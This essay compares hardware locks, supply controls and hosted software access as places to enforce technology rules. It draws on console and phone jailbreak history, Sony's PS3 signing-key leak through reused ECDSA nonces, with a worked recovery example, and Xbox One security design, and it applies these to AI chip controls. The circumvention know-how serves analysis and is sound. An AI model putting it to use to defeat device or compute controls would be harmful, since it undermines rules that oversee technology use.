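# Control through devices and control through software access: which lasts longer, and why

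## Where a rule about technology can be enforced

Governments and companies that want to control who uses a technology, and for what, rarely enforce their rules on users one at a time. They usually enforce them at a chokepoint, a place in the making, selling or running of a technology where a few actors can control many users. Customs offices, chip makers, app stores and data centres are all chokepoints. They differ in how hard they are to get around, and in what the rule-maker can do after someone does.

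People who compare chokepoints often argue that control through a device or platform is harder to sustain than control over access to software. The owner of a device can take it apart at home and publish any method that gets around the control, while a company that runs software on its own machines can refuse to serve someone. Game consoles are the main test case. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar but broader argument about AI policy, that chips are not a permanent chokepoint and that "any single point of control will be circumvented". Since this applies to servers as well as chips, anyone who accepts it can prefer control through servers only on the ground that it fails more slowly.

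### Four places to enforce a rule

The simplest method is to control supply, meaning who may make, import or buy the hardware. In March 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped authorising new models of foreign-made home router unless the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security clears them. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the US. People could keep the routers they had, and shops could go on selling models the agency had already approved (FCC, 2026). Even a new variant of an approved model needs fresh authorisation, according to *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The rule therefore restricts which new devices can enter the market, but it doesn't affect the routers already in people's homes or control what buyers do with the ones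 they purchase.

By contrast, anyone may buy a product with a device lock, but a mechanism inside it limits what the owner can do. In many printers, a chip in the toner cartridge identifies it to the printer, so the manufacturer can block rival cartridges. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* describes a long contest between printer makers and independent cartridge makers, in which both sides acted lawfully.

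An operating system or app store can also serve as the gate. *Case Study* (2023), a set of MIT course notes on iOS security, explains that only approved developers can write iPhone apps and that each app is reviewed. Reviewers check for malware and enforce business rules, such as the one that sends digital purchases through Apple's own payment system. This kind of gate can fail without anyone breaking it. In the XcodeGhost case, reviewers missed malware that a doctored copy of Apple's programming tools had put into honest developers' apps. The store is only a gate if the phone blocks software from elsewhere, so Apple's control over apps depends on a device lock. Most Android phones have long let their owners install apps from other sources, so the official store has had much less power to exclude apps.

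Finally, the provider can keep the software on its own servers, as with a chatbot used through a website. At 5:21 on a Friday afternoon in June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US export control directive to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that it would disable both models for every customer, since it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown shortly after midnight. Users had no copies of the models to run in the meantime. Restoring access was about as simple. On 30 June the company announced, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, that the government had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day. The episode is good evidence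 that control through servers is fast and far-reaching, but rather poor evidence that it is precise, since an order about foreign nationals also shut out Americans.

### Two meanings of "hardware" and two of "software"

"Regulating hardware" can mean limiting who receives a device or building limits on the owner's use into the device itself. The two are easy to confuse in AI policy because both apply to the same chips. An export control stops a seller from shipping chips to certain buyers, while an on-chip mechanism would be built into the chips every buyer receives. For example, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each AI chip, each of which would check for a current authorisation and block essential operations without it.

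Control over devices fails when a working chip is smuggled to someone who isn't allowed to have it, while control through software fails when a legitimate owner defeats the lock, as with a jailbroken console. Smugglers also have to move every chip, but a method of defeating a lock may spread as a download. Chatham House doubts chip controls because of a grey market, gaps in enforcement and algorithms that need less hardware. These are weaknesses in controlling supply, not evidence that a lock inside a chip would break. Likewise, decades of hacked consoles are little evidence of whether customs officers can stop smuggled chips.

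"Software" can also mean two things, a file that people hold or a service that they connect to. A file is among the hardest things to control, because it is easy to copy and the publisher cannot recall the copies. This applies to AI models with open weights, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. According to Verdict's coverage of a 2024 University of Cambridge report, the researchers looked to hardware because people can duplicate data and algorithms, whereas a handful of companies make the chips. With hosted access, the software stays on the provider's machines, so the provider can refuse, watch or end each use.

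The claim that control over access to software lasts longer is plausible for hosted access but plainly wrong for files. A publisher who wants to restrict a file after releasing it usually has to rely on a lock in the device that opens it, as console makers do with copied games. The useful comparison is therefore between device locks and hosted access, with supply control as a separate candidate.

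A company that runs a server can also control hardware that somebody else owns. Humphries collects cases of this in *You Bought It, They Bricked It*, including the Revolv smart-home hub, which sold for $299. After Nest bought the company, it shut down the cloud service that the hubs needed, and every hub stopped working even though the hardware was intact.

### How a device lock works

A device lock is unusual in security engineering because it has to keep out the customer. Adam Shostack and Bruce Schneier once warned smart card designers not to treat the split between the card's owner and the software's owner as unbreakable, since attackers are very good at getting hardware sent to them. (A reader quotes the passage in a comment on Schneier's *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5* (2021).) The usual design assumes that the owner will have the device and relies on a secret that never leaves the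 manufacturer.

That secret is a signing key. The manufacturer generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one, and puts the public one in every device. For each software release, the manufacturer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The device checks the signature with the public key. That key cannot make signatures, so an owner who reads it out of the chip still cannot sign code. To run other code, the owner must obtain the private key, get the device to skip the check, or find a flaw in the code that passes it.

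Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a chain of trust, in which each piece of code checks Apple's signature on the next before running it. On an iPhone the chain begins with the boot ROM, the first code the processor runs, which nobody can change after the chip is made. The boot ROM contains Apple's root public key and uses it to check iBoot, the program that loads the operating system. iBoot then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system. Nothing checks the boot ROM itself. If a stage fails its check, the phone stops, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings. Android phones follow a similar scheme. Android's *Use Verified Boot* describes how they also check parts of the system too large to fit in memory, comparing them with a tree of hashes as the phone reads them. A mismatch can force a restart.

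Updates let the manufacturer repair any link except the first. But an old release still carries a genuine signature, so an attacker could reinstall it and exploit a flaw that the new release fixed. Android guards against such rollbacks by recording the latest version in tamper-evident storage and refusing to start anything older. The Austrian firm A-SIT Plus notes that not all devices advertise this protection.

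One of the best-known device locks, Apple's, depends partly on a server. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, a device sends Apple the hashes of a release's parts, its own chip's unique identifier and a random number for that one request before installing the release. The server checks whether Apple still permits the release and, if so, signs an approval valid only for that chip. Once Apple stops signing an old version, owners can no longer install it in the ordinary way, even if they kept the file.

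The last component is attestation, a signed message by which a device proves to a distant server what it is and what software it runs. In *RFC 9334*, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the device supplies evidence about itself, a verifier appraises it, and a "relying party", such as a bank, decides whether to deal with the device. On Android, protected hardware holds the signing key, and the signed message includes whether the phone's bootloader is locked and which key approved its operating system. Android's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to check the message on a separate server, because a compromised phone could falsify the result. The server's operator also decides which results to accept. According to the *Attestation compatibility guide* from GrapheneOS, an alternative Android system, an app's operator can add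 the keys of other operating systems to its approved list. If a bank's app rejects a phone running one of those systems, the bank has chosen to reject it, since the hardware doesn't require this.

### What owners change when they break one

A jailbreak removes a device's lock so that it can run unapproved software. It usually exploits a bug in code that the manufacturer wrote and signed. Signed code can still have bugs because a signature proves only where the code came from. The MIT notes give the example of checkra1n, an iPhone jailbreak. Apple's boot ROM could accept code over a USB cable, and bugs in its complicated USB code let outsiders run their own programs. Apple could never repair the affected phones because nobody can update a boot ROM.

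The checkra1n jailbreak removed the signature check only until the phone restarted. The chain of trust then ran again from the beginning, and the owner had to repeat the exploit. Any jailbreak that is lost at each restart can broadly be called "tethered", but ios.cfw.guide's *Types of Jailbreak* separates fully tethered from semi-tethered ones. A fully tethered phone cannot start without a computer, whereas a semi-tethered phone starts normally in its locked state and needs the computer only to jailbreak it again. An untethered jailbreak survives restarts by itself. The distinction affects how many people jailbreak their phones, and the guide observes that most users avoid the semi-tethered kind when they can.

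A modchip is a small circuit added to a device to defeat its lock. The first PlayStation checked each disc for a signal in a wobble near the inner edge, which ordinary CD writers could not reproduce. Prado's *Breaking the console* describes the typical modchip as a microcontroller, soldered to the main board, that supplied the expected signal whatever disc was in the drive. The chip left the console's software unchanged, but that software had no second check, so a copied game ran like an original. Each console needed its own chip and soldering, a disadvantage compared with jailbreaks that people can download.

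Alternative firmware goes further and replaces the low-level software that starts and runs the device. Some devices permit this, but on a locked device the owner first needs a jailbreak or a modchip. Humphries stresses that the owner may still lack drivers for the hardware. His own project avoided that problem by leaving the firmware of Apple's discontinued AirPort routers in place. Working with an AI coding agent, he rebuilt the undocumented protocol that Apple's management app uses to configure them. He estimates that repeating the job with his method would take four to five days of human work, compared with months for manual reverse engineering. The estimate comes from one product family, and he did not defeat the signature check on the firmware. He also says that knowing the protocol is not enough if a device requires the vendor's credentials, a passed attestation or a cloud service.

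### What it means for control to last

Locks vary widely in how well they resist attack. *Tamper Resistance* reports that researchers who took apart remote car keys and a common type of transport card found weaknesses that compromised whole product lines. The same chapter describes a bank security module, the IBM 4758, whose hardware Anderson and his students never worked out how to attack, though they did extract secrets by sending its software unexpected sequences of commands. The 4758 is only partly encouraging as a precedent, because the bank that owns it wants the protection to hold, while a console owner wants the opposite. Knowing that locks get broken is not enough to judge how well a particular lock will last, but four measures make that easier.

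- **Time to the first public break.** The clock runs from the day of sale to the day somebody publishes a working method. It can flatter a lock, because private breaks may come earlier, and it depends on what counts. Prado knows of no widely documented public break of the PlayStation 4's hardware root of trust, yet several published exploits run unauthorised software on it after a normal start.
- **Share of devices affected.** A flaw may exist only in some hardware revisions or firmware versions. The share that owners could open is also different from the share they do open, and a rule-maker usually cares about the second.
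- **Cost per device.** If finding a break costs F and applying it to each further device costs c, then opening n devices costs F + nc in total, or F/n + c each. With invented numbers, a million-dollar search spread over a million devices comes to one dollar apiece when c is zero, and to $501 when each device needs $500 of laboratory work.
- **Time to repair.** Microsoft closed one attack on the Xbox 360 with a software update. It could answer another, the Reset Glitch Hack of 2011, only in later versions of the hardware, and consoles already sold stayed open.

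Cost per device, c, probably deserves the most attention. When a break can be copied, c is close to zero, and once one person succeeds, everyone can use the same break. Writing about locks in AI chips, the blogger struct (2024) contrasts a software flaw that opens every chip with a design that makes the attacker use custom equipment to extract a different key from each one. The attacker's resources also matter. In 1991, IBM engineers sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, a scheme that *Tamper Resistance* considers dated because outsiders can now rent the equipment those organisations use.

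The same measures apply, with some adaptation, to the other places where a rule can be enforced. For a supply control, the cost per device is the smuggler's mark-up. For a hosted service, someone might break the control with a false identity or a resold account, and the provider may be able to repair the break in minutes if it notices.

People draw four different conclusions from the record. Some say owners always break device locks in the end, so no lasting rule should depend on locks. Others say a lock only has to last long enough to serve its purpose, and many did so before they were broken. Supporters of hosted access would control access at the server, so that users never hold the thing the rule protects. For AI specifically, some favour control through chips, because few companies can make them and nobody can copy them like a file.

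## The view that device locks are always broken in the end

The most pessimistic reading of the record is that owners eventually defeat any lock on a device they possess, so nobody should rely on one to enforce a lasting rule. Security researchers have based this argument on how such devices work, while console hackers have based it on how long the locks on each new console lasted.

### The owner as the attacker

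Schneier and Shostack (1999), in *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do*, gave the classic version of the first argument, using smart cards, the plastic cards with a small computer inside that banks and pay-TV companies issue. One person usually controls the machine, programs and data on a desktop computer. A smart card divides that control among as many as six parties, and each division creates a new way for one party to attack another. The division that matters for device locks is between the person who holds the card and the company that owns the data on it. If a card stores money as a number, for example, a customer who can change the number can create money. Schneier and Shostack call this arrangement "a very risky situation for the data owner".

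Locking a device against its own holder is risky partly because the holder has so much time. A thief must work on a stolen card quickly, before the owner notices, but the rightful holder can take it to a laboratory, try whatever he likes, and destroy a few more cards to learn how they work. By 1999 people had been doing this to pay-TV cards for years. *Tamper Resistance* traces much of the early effort to 1993, when satellite broadcasts of "Star Trek" that viewers across Europe had watched for years became encrypted. In Germany nobody could buy the channel legally, and many computer science students looked for flaws.

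The hardware also stays the same after it is sold, while methods of attack improve. A manufacturer can update software, but it cannot add shielding to chips that customers already have. In *Tamper Resistance*, Ross Anderson describes advising the manufacturer Actel in 2001 on a chip with countermeasures against every attack the team knew about. By 2009 his colleague Sergei Skorobogatov had found a way to read the chip's encryption keys from the faint light its transistors gave off, using a detector sold to amateur astronomers.

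Finally, one person breaking a lock may be enough to let everyone else get around it. The writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow made this point in his *Microsoft Research DRM talk* (2004) about digital rights management (DRM), the locks that publishers put on music and films. In ordinary cryptography, a sender and a receiver keep a key secret from an eavesdropper. With a DVD, Doctorow explained, the receiver is the attacker. The studio has to put the decryption key in the buyer's player, because otherwise the disc would be useless. Once an expert has extracted the film, anyone who can use a search engine can find a copy.

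*The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011) describes how the publisher's task grows once the file is encrypted. The publisher must stop the user from saving the decrypted version and from finding the key. Then it must stop users from sharing files they have unlocked, telling each other how they did it, and passing on the key. The talk extends the argument to devices in general. Engineers don't know how to build a computer that can run every program except the ones somebody dislikes, so a console is a complete computer with added software that blocks its owner's programs. Whoever breaks the lock only has to remove that block, because the machine can already run the programs.

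This reasoning is strongest for locks that hide a secret inside the device, as DVD players and pay-TV cards do. It is weaker for a console that checks signatures, because the key inside the console is public and cannot be used to sign anything. The owner has to make the console misbehave instead. There is no proof that he always can, so people who hold the pessimistic view rely on experience.

### Steil's table

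Broken device locks go back at least to the Nintendo Entertainment System of 1985. Nintendo put identical chips in the console and in every licensed cartridge, and the console kept resetting itself unless the two produced the same sequence. Prado explains that the scheme had no secret key, so it depended on nobody working out what the chips did. Atari's publishing subsidiary Tengen worked it out and made its own version of the chip. Owners also found that they could defeat the lock by cutting a pin on the chip inside the console.

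Michael Steil, a regular guest in the console-hacking talks at the Chaos Communication Congress, a German hacker conference, turned this sort of history into a thesis. In 2007 he showed a slide arguing that "Linux is inevitable": if a manufacturer locks a system down, somebody will eventually hack it and run Linux, the free operating system, on it. Steil (2010), in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, published the slide with an updated version, which has these entries. (The dbox2 was a pay-TV receiver, and "homebrew" means programs that hobbyists write without the manufacturer's approval.)

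| Device | Year listed | Time to break | Hacked for | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | unknown | piracy | none listed |
| dbox2 | 2000 | 3 months | Linux | pay-TV decoding |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | homebrew | piracy |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | piracy |
| iPod | 2001 | under 12 months | Linux | none listed |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | homebrew | piracy |
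| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | 2 months | homebrew | piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | leaked keys |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years | piracy, homebrew | none listed |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux | piracy |
| Apple TV | 2007 | 2 weeks | Linux | piracy |
| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days | homebrew, network unlocking | piracy |
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day | homebrew | piracy |

Half of the devices for which the time is known were broken within three months. Steil notes that devices with better security generally lasted longer. The GameCube is an exception, because its protection was weak but lasted a year. He thinks hackers neglected it because the more powerful Xbox came out at about the same time. He also thinks newer devices were broken faster because more people were trying to break them.

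He is mainly interested, though, in why people broke the locks. He says hobbyists break them because they want to run their own software on a machine they paid for. Piracy follows because the same lock often blocks both hobbyists' programs and copied games.

The methods varied widely. The original Xbox's first start-up code was secret, but it crossed a connection on the circuit board unencrypted, and the engineer Andrew Huang read it there with custom equipment. Hackers opened the Wii through a flaw in how a genuine, signed game loaded saved files. They prepared a file in which the name of the hero's horse was too long for the memory reserved for it, and the excess let them run their own code.

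### What happened when Sony removed Linux

The PlayStation 3 is the most interesting entry because Sony let owners install Linux for its first three years. This option, called Other OS, ran Linux under a hypervisor, a supervising program that blocked access to some of the hardware, including the full graphics features. This limited access seems to have been enough, as nobody published a general break during that time.

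In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without Other OS. George Hotz, already known for hacking the iPhone, broke into the hypervisor in January 2010, but his method was unreliable and gave nobody a practical way to run their own programs. In April Sony's firmware update 3.21 removed Other OS from the older consoles too. Owners who declined the update lost online play. In August a company called OzMods announced PSJailbreak, a USB device that let the console run homebrew software and copies of games. Hackers soon worked out how it functioned and got the method working on other devices, so people no longer needed to buy the original.

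Steil argued that the PlayStation 3's time unbroken should be counted from when Sony closed the system. By that count it lasted 12 months, the same as the Xbox 360, whose protection he considered similar. When he presented this at the congress in December 2010, he cautioned that "correlation is not causation", according to the transcript in a lawsuit over the removal of Linux, DLA Piper's *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010). Another speaker at the same session thought Other OS, the Linux feature, had been a deterrent and pointed out that its users were the hackers, so by removing it Sony had annoyed the customers best able to retaliate.

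This is the best evidence about motive in the table, because the console's protection stayed broadly the same while the owners' reasons for attacking it changed. But it is only one case, and it is awkward for Steil because the first practical break came from a company whose product played copied games. He concedes that piracy seems to have been a key motivation this time. One reader of his post doubted that anyone could have developed PSJailbreak in the four months after April. That objection is fair if the firmware update was the trigger, but weaker if the trigger was the slim model, which had been on sale for eleven months.

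### The quarrel over motives

Other readers rejected the whole account. One, John, asked why anyone would spend thousands of dollars developing a hack and then sell $150 modchips if the customers were hobbyists. He alleged that several of the Linux hackers also wrote code for piracy groups. He said he had once released a hack himself and had added features to prevent piracy only to protect himself, since the hack had been meant for piracy all along.

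A participant called Felix wrote the replies. He was apparently Felix Domke, who had described in a 2007 talk how he hacked the Xbox 360. He asked for one good example from the table of a hack that began with serious money. He estimated that Huang's work on the Xbox had needed less than $200 of equipment and one console. In his experience, individuals find the first way in and businesses exploit it later, because few investors will pay for research that may produce nothing.

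Neither man produced records, and hackers have an obvious reason to prefer the nobler explanation. Steil also overstates his case when he claims in his post that nobody made any of the listed hacks to run copied games. The table gives piracy as the motive for the PlayStation 2 hack, and he made an exception for it at the congress. At most, the evidence probably shows that hobbyists often broke the locks first and that the people who followed them were often pirates.

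If hobbyists do most of the difficult work of breaking a lock, a manufacturer can protect it by giving them a legitimate way to run their own programs, as Sony did until 2009. This helps little if pirates would have done the work anyway.

### What counts as "hacked"

Another problem is that "hacked" doesn't mean the same thing in every row of the table. In 2006 people rewrote the software in the Xbox 360's disc drive so that the console would accept copied games. Steil leaves this out because it didn't let anyone run their own programs, and gives the Xbox 360 a time of 12 months for a different attack. The hackers at the 2010 congress took the same view and said they didn't care about piracy. But a games publisher would have cared mainly about piracy, and would have considered the lock broken once copied discs worked.

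Another reader complained that Steil was comparing very different security breaches. Attackers had broken the entire chain of trust on the original Xbox, but on the Xbox 360 they had found a bug in a later stage, which Microsoft could fix. The choice of event matters a lot, since the time listed for the iPhone is one month on the 2007 slide and 11 days in the 2010 version.

Steil also covers only thirteen devices and doesn't explain how he picked them. A reader noticed that the Sega Dreamcast was missing. Hackers had got it to start software from ordinary recordable CDs, so including it would have helped Steil's case, and there is no sign that he chose devices to support his thesis. But he restricts the claim to "popular" systems, so his table would leave out any lock that survived because nobody cared about the device.

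### How Sony lost its signing key

PSJailbreak exploited a bug that Sony could fix, but the next break was much worse. On 29 December 2010, in *Console Hacking 2010*, the group fail0verflow (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) announced that it could calculate the private key Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software. This was possible because Sony's signatures gave the key away. Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail* (2010) reported that the group had got the console to reveal the key, but the key had never been in the console.

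Sony used a standard signature method called ECDSA. The signer has a private key, d, and computes a hash of the software, z. For each signature the signer also picks a fresh random number, k, and keeps it secret. The signature is a pair of numbers, r and s. The first depends only on k, and the second is

s = (z + r·d) / k

All the arithmetic is modulo a fixed number, so only the remainder after division by that number counts. Dividing by k means multiplying by the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k. An outsider who has the software and its signature knows z, r and s. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d, which the outsider cannot solve.

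Sony's software used the same k repeatedly. Since r depends only on k, anybody comparing two signatures could see the repetition, because r was the same in both. Two such signatures give

s1·k = z1 + r·d

s2·k = z2 + r·d

Subtracting the second line from the first removes d altogether, so that

k = (z1 − z2) / (s1 − s2)

and putting k back into the first line gives the private key:

d = (s1·k − z1) / r

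An example with small numbers, modulo 23, shows that it works. Suppose r = 9, the first signature has z1 = 4 and s1 = 18, and the second has z2 = 10 and s2 = 10. Then z1 − z2 = −6, which reduces to 17, and s1 − s2 = 8. Dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 3, because 8 × 3 = 24, which reduces to 1. So k is 17 × 3 = 51, which reduces to 5. Next, s1·k = 18 × 5 = 90, which reduces to 21, and subtracting z1 gives 17. Dividing by r = 9 is the same as multiplying by 18, so d is 17 × 18 = 306, which reduces to 7.

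The attacker can now sign anything. For a new program with z = 3, he can reuse k = 5 and r = 9. Then z + r·d = 3 + 63 = 66, which reduces to 20, and dividing by 5 gives s = 4. A console would accept the pair (9, 4) as if Sony had made it. Real signatures use much larger numbers, but a computer does the same steps almost instantly.

A commenter on Slashdot (2010) stressed that the fault was in how Sony made signatures, not in the keys. Prado describes one constant used in every signature, while a newsgroup reply to Grieu (2011) quotes an observation that each signing key seemed to have its own repeated number. The algebra works in both cases because it needs only two signatures made with the same key and the same k.

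SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reported that within days Hotz published the console's root key, with an offer to help any of the three console makers secure their next machine. Sony sued him and later settled, but this could not make the key secret again.

Sony also could not cancel the key the way a bank cancels a stolen card. Shops check with the bank whether a card is still good, but a console checks signatures itself, using the public key that Sony gave it, and a forged signature passes the same test as a genuine one. To withdraw the key, Sony would have had to change what each console trusted. Prado explains that this was difficult because the key was built into the console's root of trust, the part on which all the later checks depend. Genuine software that customers already owned was also signed with the old keys, so a console that simply rejected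 those signatures would have rejected its owner's games. And an owner who wanted to use the leaked key had good reason to refuse an update. By then, Sony had sold more than 35 million of the consoles, according to the abstract of bushing and colleagues' talk.

### From every lock so far to every lock

The PlayStation 3 may be the best-known failure of a device lock, but it is weaker evidence for the owner-as-attacker argument than it seems. The key was recoverable because of a programming mistake, not because attackers had the console. If Sony had used a new random number for each signature, calculating the key would have been impossible. Manufacturers make the same mistake in products whose owners want the security to hold. *Randomness of random in Cisco ASA*, a presentation by CryptoExperts and France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, reports about 82,000 repeated numbers in signatures from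 Cisco's network security devices, or 26% of the total.

A defender of the pessimistic view can reply that there is always some mistake. A console contains an enormous amount of code, and the manufacturer has to get all of it right, while the attacker needs only one error. Prado similarly says that, given enough resources and motivation, people eventually exploit any sufficiently complex system. This is a good argument, and probably the best one for expecting the pattern to continue. But it depends on complexity and effort, which vary, so it gives less reason to expect failure in a small, simple mechanism or in one that few people want to defeat.

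The fact that all thirteen locks were broken does not by itself prove that every lock will fail. If one lock in five were unbreakable, a random and independent sample of thirteen would still contain only breakable locks about 5% of the time. These thirteen were neither random nor independent, since many of the same people attacked several of the devices and each manufacturer reused its ideas.

A few unbroken locks also count against this view, such as the hardware of the IBM 4758 and the PlayStation 4's root of trust. Pessimists can reply that these locks have not been broken yet, and that reply has sometimes proved right. For example, in 2026 researchers presented an attack that broke the boot ROM of the original Xbox One. However, a prediction with no deadline can never be proved wrong, and it is of little use to someone who has to decide whether a lock will last five years.

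Anderson's own forecasts moved in both directions. In 2001 he wrote that he knew of no technology that could make a smart card resist "a skilled and determined attacker". In the second edition of his book, in 2007, he called this "still almost true", but added that an attacker might be delayed by a year and spend more than a million dollars, with no certainty of success. By 2019 he thought attackers were catching up again, and suspected that the cost of cloning a card would fall to tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps to only thousands. Anderson spent decades breaking such chips, and his estimates show the cost of an attack rising and falling, which doesn't establish that every lock must fail.

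Steil himself writes that if Sony had kept Other OS, which let owners run Linux, the PlayStation 3 would have been the first system that nobody hacked. If he is right, hackers will inevitably get Linux running, but they break the lock only when it stands in the way. That is a much narrower claim than the one people usually take from his table, that every device lock is eventually broken.

### Whether one break makes a lock useless

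Even if every lock fails eventually, a lock may still be useful after its first failure. Doctorow disagrees, at least for DRM. He answers the common defence that a lock is only a "speedbump" for ordinary people by saying that they can download what an expert has unlocked. Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft had already reached a similar conclusion in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They assume that some users will overcome any copy protection on a mass-market product, and that others will then copy the result.

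This view is convincing for films, because once somebody has put an unlocked copy online, everybody else can watch it without touching the lock on their own player. But a console hacker can share only the method, so every other owner still has to apply it to their own console, with some risk of ruining it.

The Wii gives a rough idea of how many owners modify their consoles. At the 2010 congress, fail0verflow's speakers put sales at about 73 million consoles and estimated that Nintendo had made about 30 million of those before fixing a start-up bug that left them open to an especially deep form of modification. Yet the Homebrew Channel, the group's free program for running unapproved software, had one million users, or about 1.4% of consoles sold. That figure misses people who fitted a chip to play copied games and never installed the channel, so the true share of modified consoles was higher,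 perhaps much higher. Still, the lock was probably restraining most Wii owners three years after hackers first ran their own code on the console.

Doctorow's Microsoft talk includes a similar case. A friend of his wanted to copy a *Toy Story* DVD to videotape because her children ruined everything they handled. She connected the machines correctly, but a copy protection system spoiled the recording. A $10 gadget would have defeated it, but she didn't know such gadgets existed. Doctorow complains that the lock stopped an honest customer and no pirates, and he expects her to download the film next time. That is a strong objection to using the lock to protect films, but the story also shows that the lock could still stop someone long after experts had beaten it.

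How much this remaining control matters depends on the rule's purpose. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, observed that the word "security" means little without answers to "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" A console maker may be content if 95% of its customers keep buying games. A rule meant to keep a dangerous capability from everyone fails as soon as one determined group gets through, however many ordinary owners never try. Biddle and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to goods sold to thousands or millions of anonymous customers, and set aside military and industrial secrets, which few people ever hold.

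The design of a lock also affects how far one successful attack can spread. Many pay-TV cards shared a single secret, so a pirate who extracted it could sell hundreds of thousands of copies. Someone who breaks into a bank card can usually rob only that card's account. Anderson thinks that for devices that go online at least occasionally, the real question is "how to stop attacks scaling". A manufacturer can make attacks harder to scale even if a skilled attacker can open any card it builds.

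## The view that a lock only has to hold long enough

Engineers who build device locks try to delay a break and make it expensive on every device, so that few owners have much to gain by the time they can get past the lock. They rarely promise that a lock will never be broken. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021), a paper on smart card chips, similarly defines hardware security as freedom from unacceptable risk rather than from all risk. On this view, a lock that fails in its twelfth year may still have fully served its maker's purpose.

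The main example is Microsoft's Xbox One, which went on sale in November 2013. Tony Chen, who worked on Xbox security from 2011 according to Microsoft's *Tony Chen* page, explained its security design publicly in 2019. A researcher broke it at the lowest level in March 2026.

### What Microsoft was trying to achieve

Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, started from much the same history as Steil but argued that the run of broken consoles had ended, because the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had each lasted nearly six years without anyone cracking them for piracy or cheating. He probably overstated the PlayStation 4's security, given the published exploits for it.

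Microsoft had a commercial reason to prevent piracy. The firmware company 3mdeb sent someone to one of Chen's talks, and its *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) explains that console makers sell the machine for less than it costs to build and earn the money back on games. Enough piracy can therefore ruin the business. The console's owner may want to break the lock to get free games or an unfair advantage online.

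Chen's team assumed that this owner would open the case and attach whatever he liked to the circuit board, so they trusted only the main processor chip. Anything that seemed to come from the flash storage, hard drive or even working memory might come from a device the owner had built to imitate them. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), reports Chen's rule that "every exposed pin" was open to attack.

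The team deliberately left out attacks on the inside of the chip. Harrison and colleagues explain that the features an attacker has to alter on a circuit board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip, so working inside a chip takes far more expensive tools. According to 3mdeb, Chen described a group that nonetheless bought several consoles, stripped the processor layer by layer and worked out where to drill. Microsoft didn't expect ordinary owners to do the same.

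The company also required that modifying a console cost more than ten games, or about $600, according to 3mdeb's notes. Harrison and colleagues give a looser version, in which tampering with the chip had to cost more than "several video games". The $600 makes most sense as a cost per console, because an owner deciding whether to modify his machine would compare that cost with what he would save on games.

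### Layers that Microsoft could afford to lose

The Xbox One's chain of trust begins in a small security processor inside the main chip. Each key is available only during the stage that needs it, then disappears until the next restart. The chip decrypts a game internally and encrypts it again with a different key before sending it to memory, so an owner who taps that connection, as Huang did on the original Xbox, gets only scrambled data. The operating system and the game run separately under a hypervisor, so an attacker who takes over one of them doesn't control the whole machine.

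Microsoft also planned for some of these layers to fail. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of the talk that announced the break, calls the layers above the boot ROM "disposable". Microsoft protected each one separately and changed the keys between versions, so an attacker who broke one version couldn't decrypt or run later updates and games. Sony couldn't recover this way when it lost control of its PlayStation 3 signing key.

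The boot ROM was the exception. According to The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a blog summary of the 2026 talk, Chen regarded a bug there as the only software mistake Microsoft could not recover from. The engineers kept the code small, at about 19 kilobytes, and added random pauses so that an attacker couldn't easily tell which step the chip had reached. About half of the roughly 300,000 instructions run at each start only add delay. Separate checks stop the console if a step is missing or out of order.

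The pessimists' argument from complexity hardly applies to a program as small as the boot ROM. The 2026 attack did not use a software bug in the boot ROM, and nobody seems to have found one.

### When a break is worth spreading

Chen's $600 target makes more sense with a little arithmetic. Suppose N owners could each gain v from a break. As before, F is the cost of finding it and c the cost per device. The break is worth spreading when

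N·v > F + N·c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are a million consoles, that breaking the lock is worth $50 to each owner, and that the research needed to break it costs $200,000. If the break is a download, c, the cost of applying it to each console, is close to zero. Owners then gain $50 million in total, and the research pays for itself once 4,000 of them have used the break.

Now suppose the same research produces a method that needs $80 of skilled soldering on every console. The gain is still $50 million, but the cost is $80.2 million. Making the research cheaper doesn't help, because even if it were free, each owner would spend $80 to gain $50. Selling more consoles doesn't help either, because every additional device adds to the loss when c is greater than v. The break is profitable only if c is less than v and more than F/(v − c) owners use it. If the soldering cost $40,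 that would mean more than 20,000 owners.

Published models of attackers have a similar structure. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) values an attack as the profit per exploit times the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding and developing the exploit. In *Strategic Remote Attestation* (2021), the attacker pays to develop an exploit only once for a whole class of devices.

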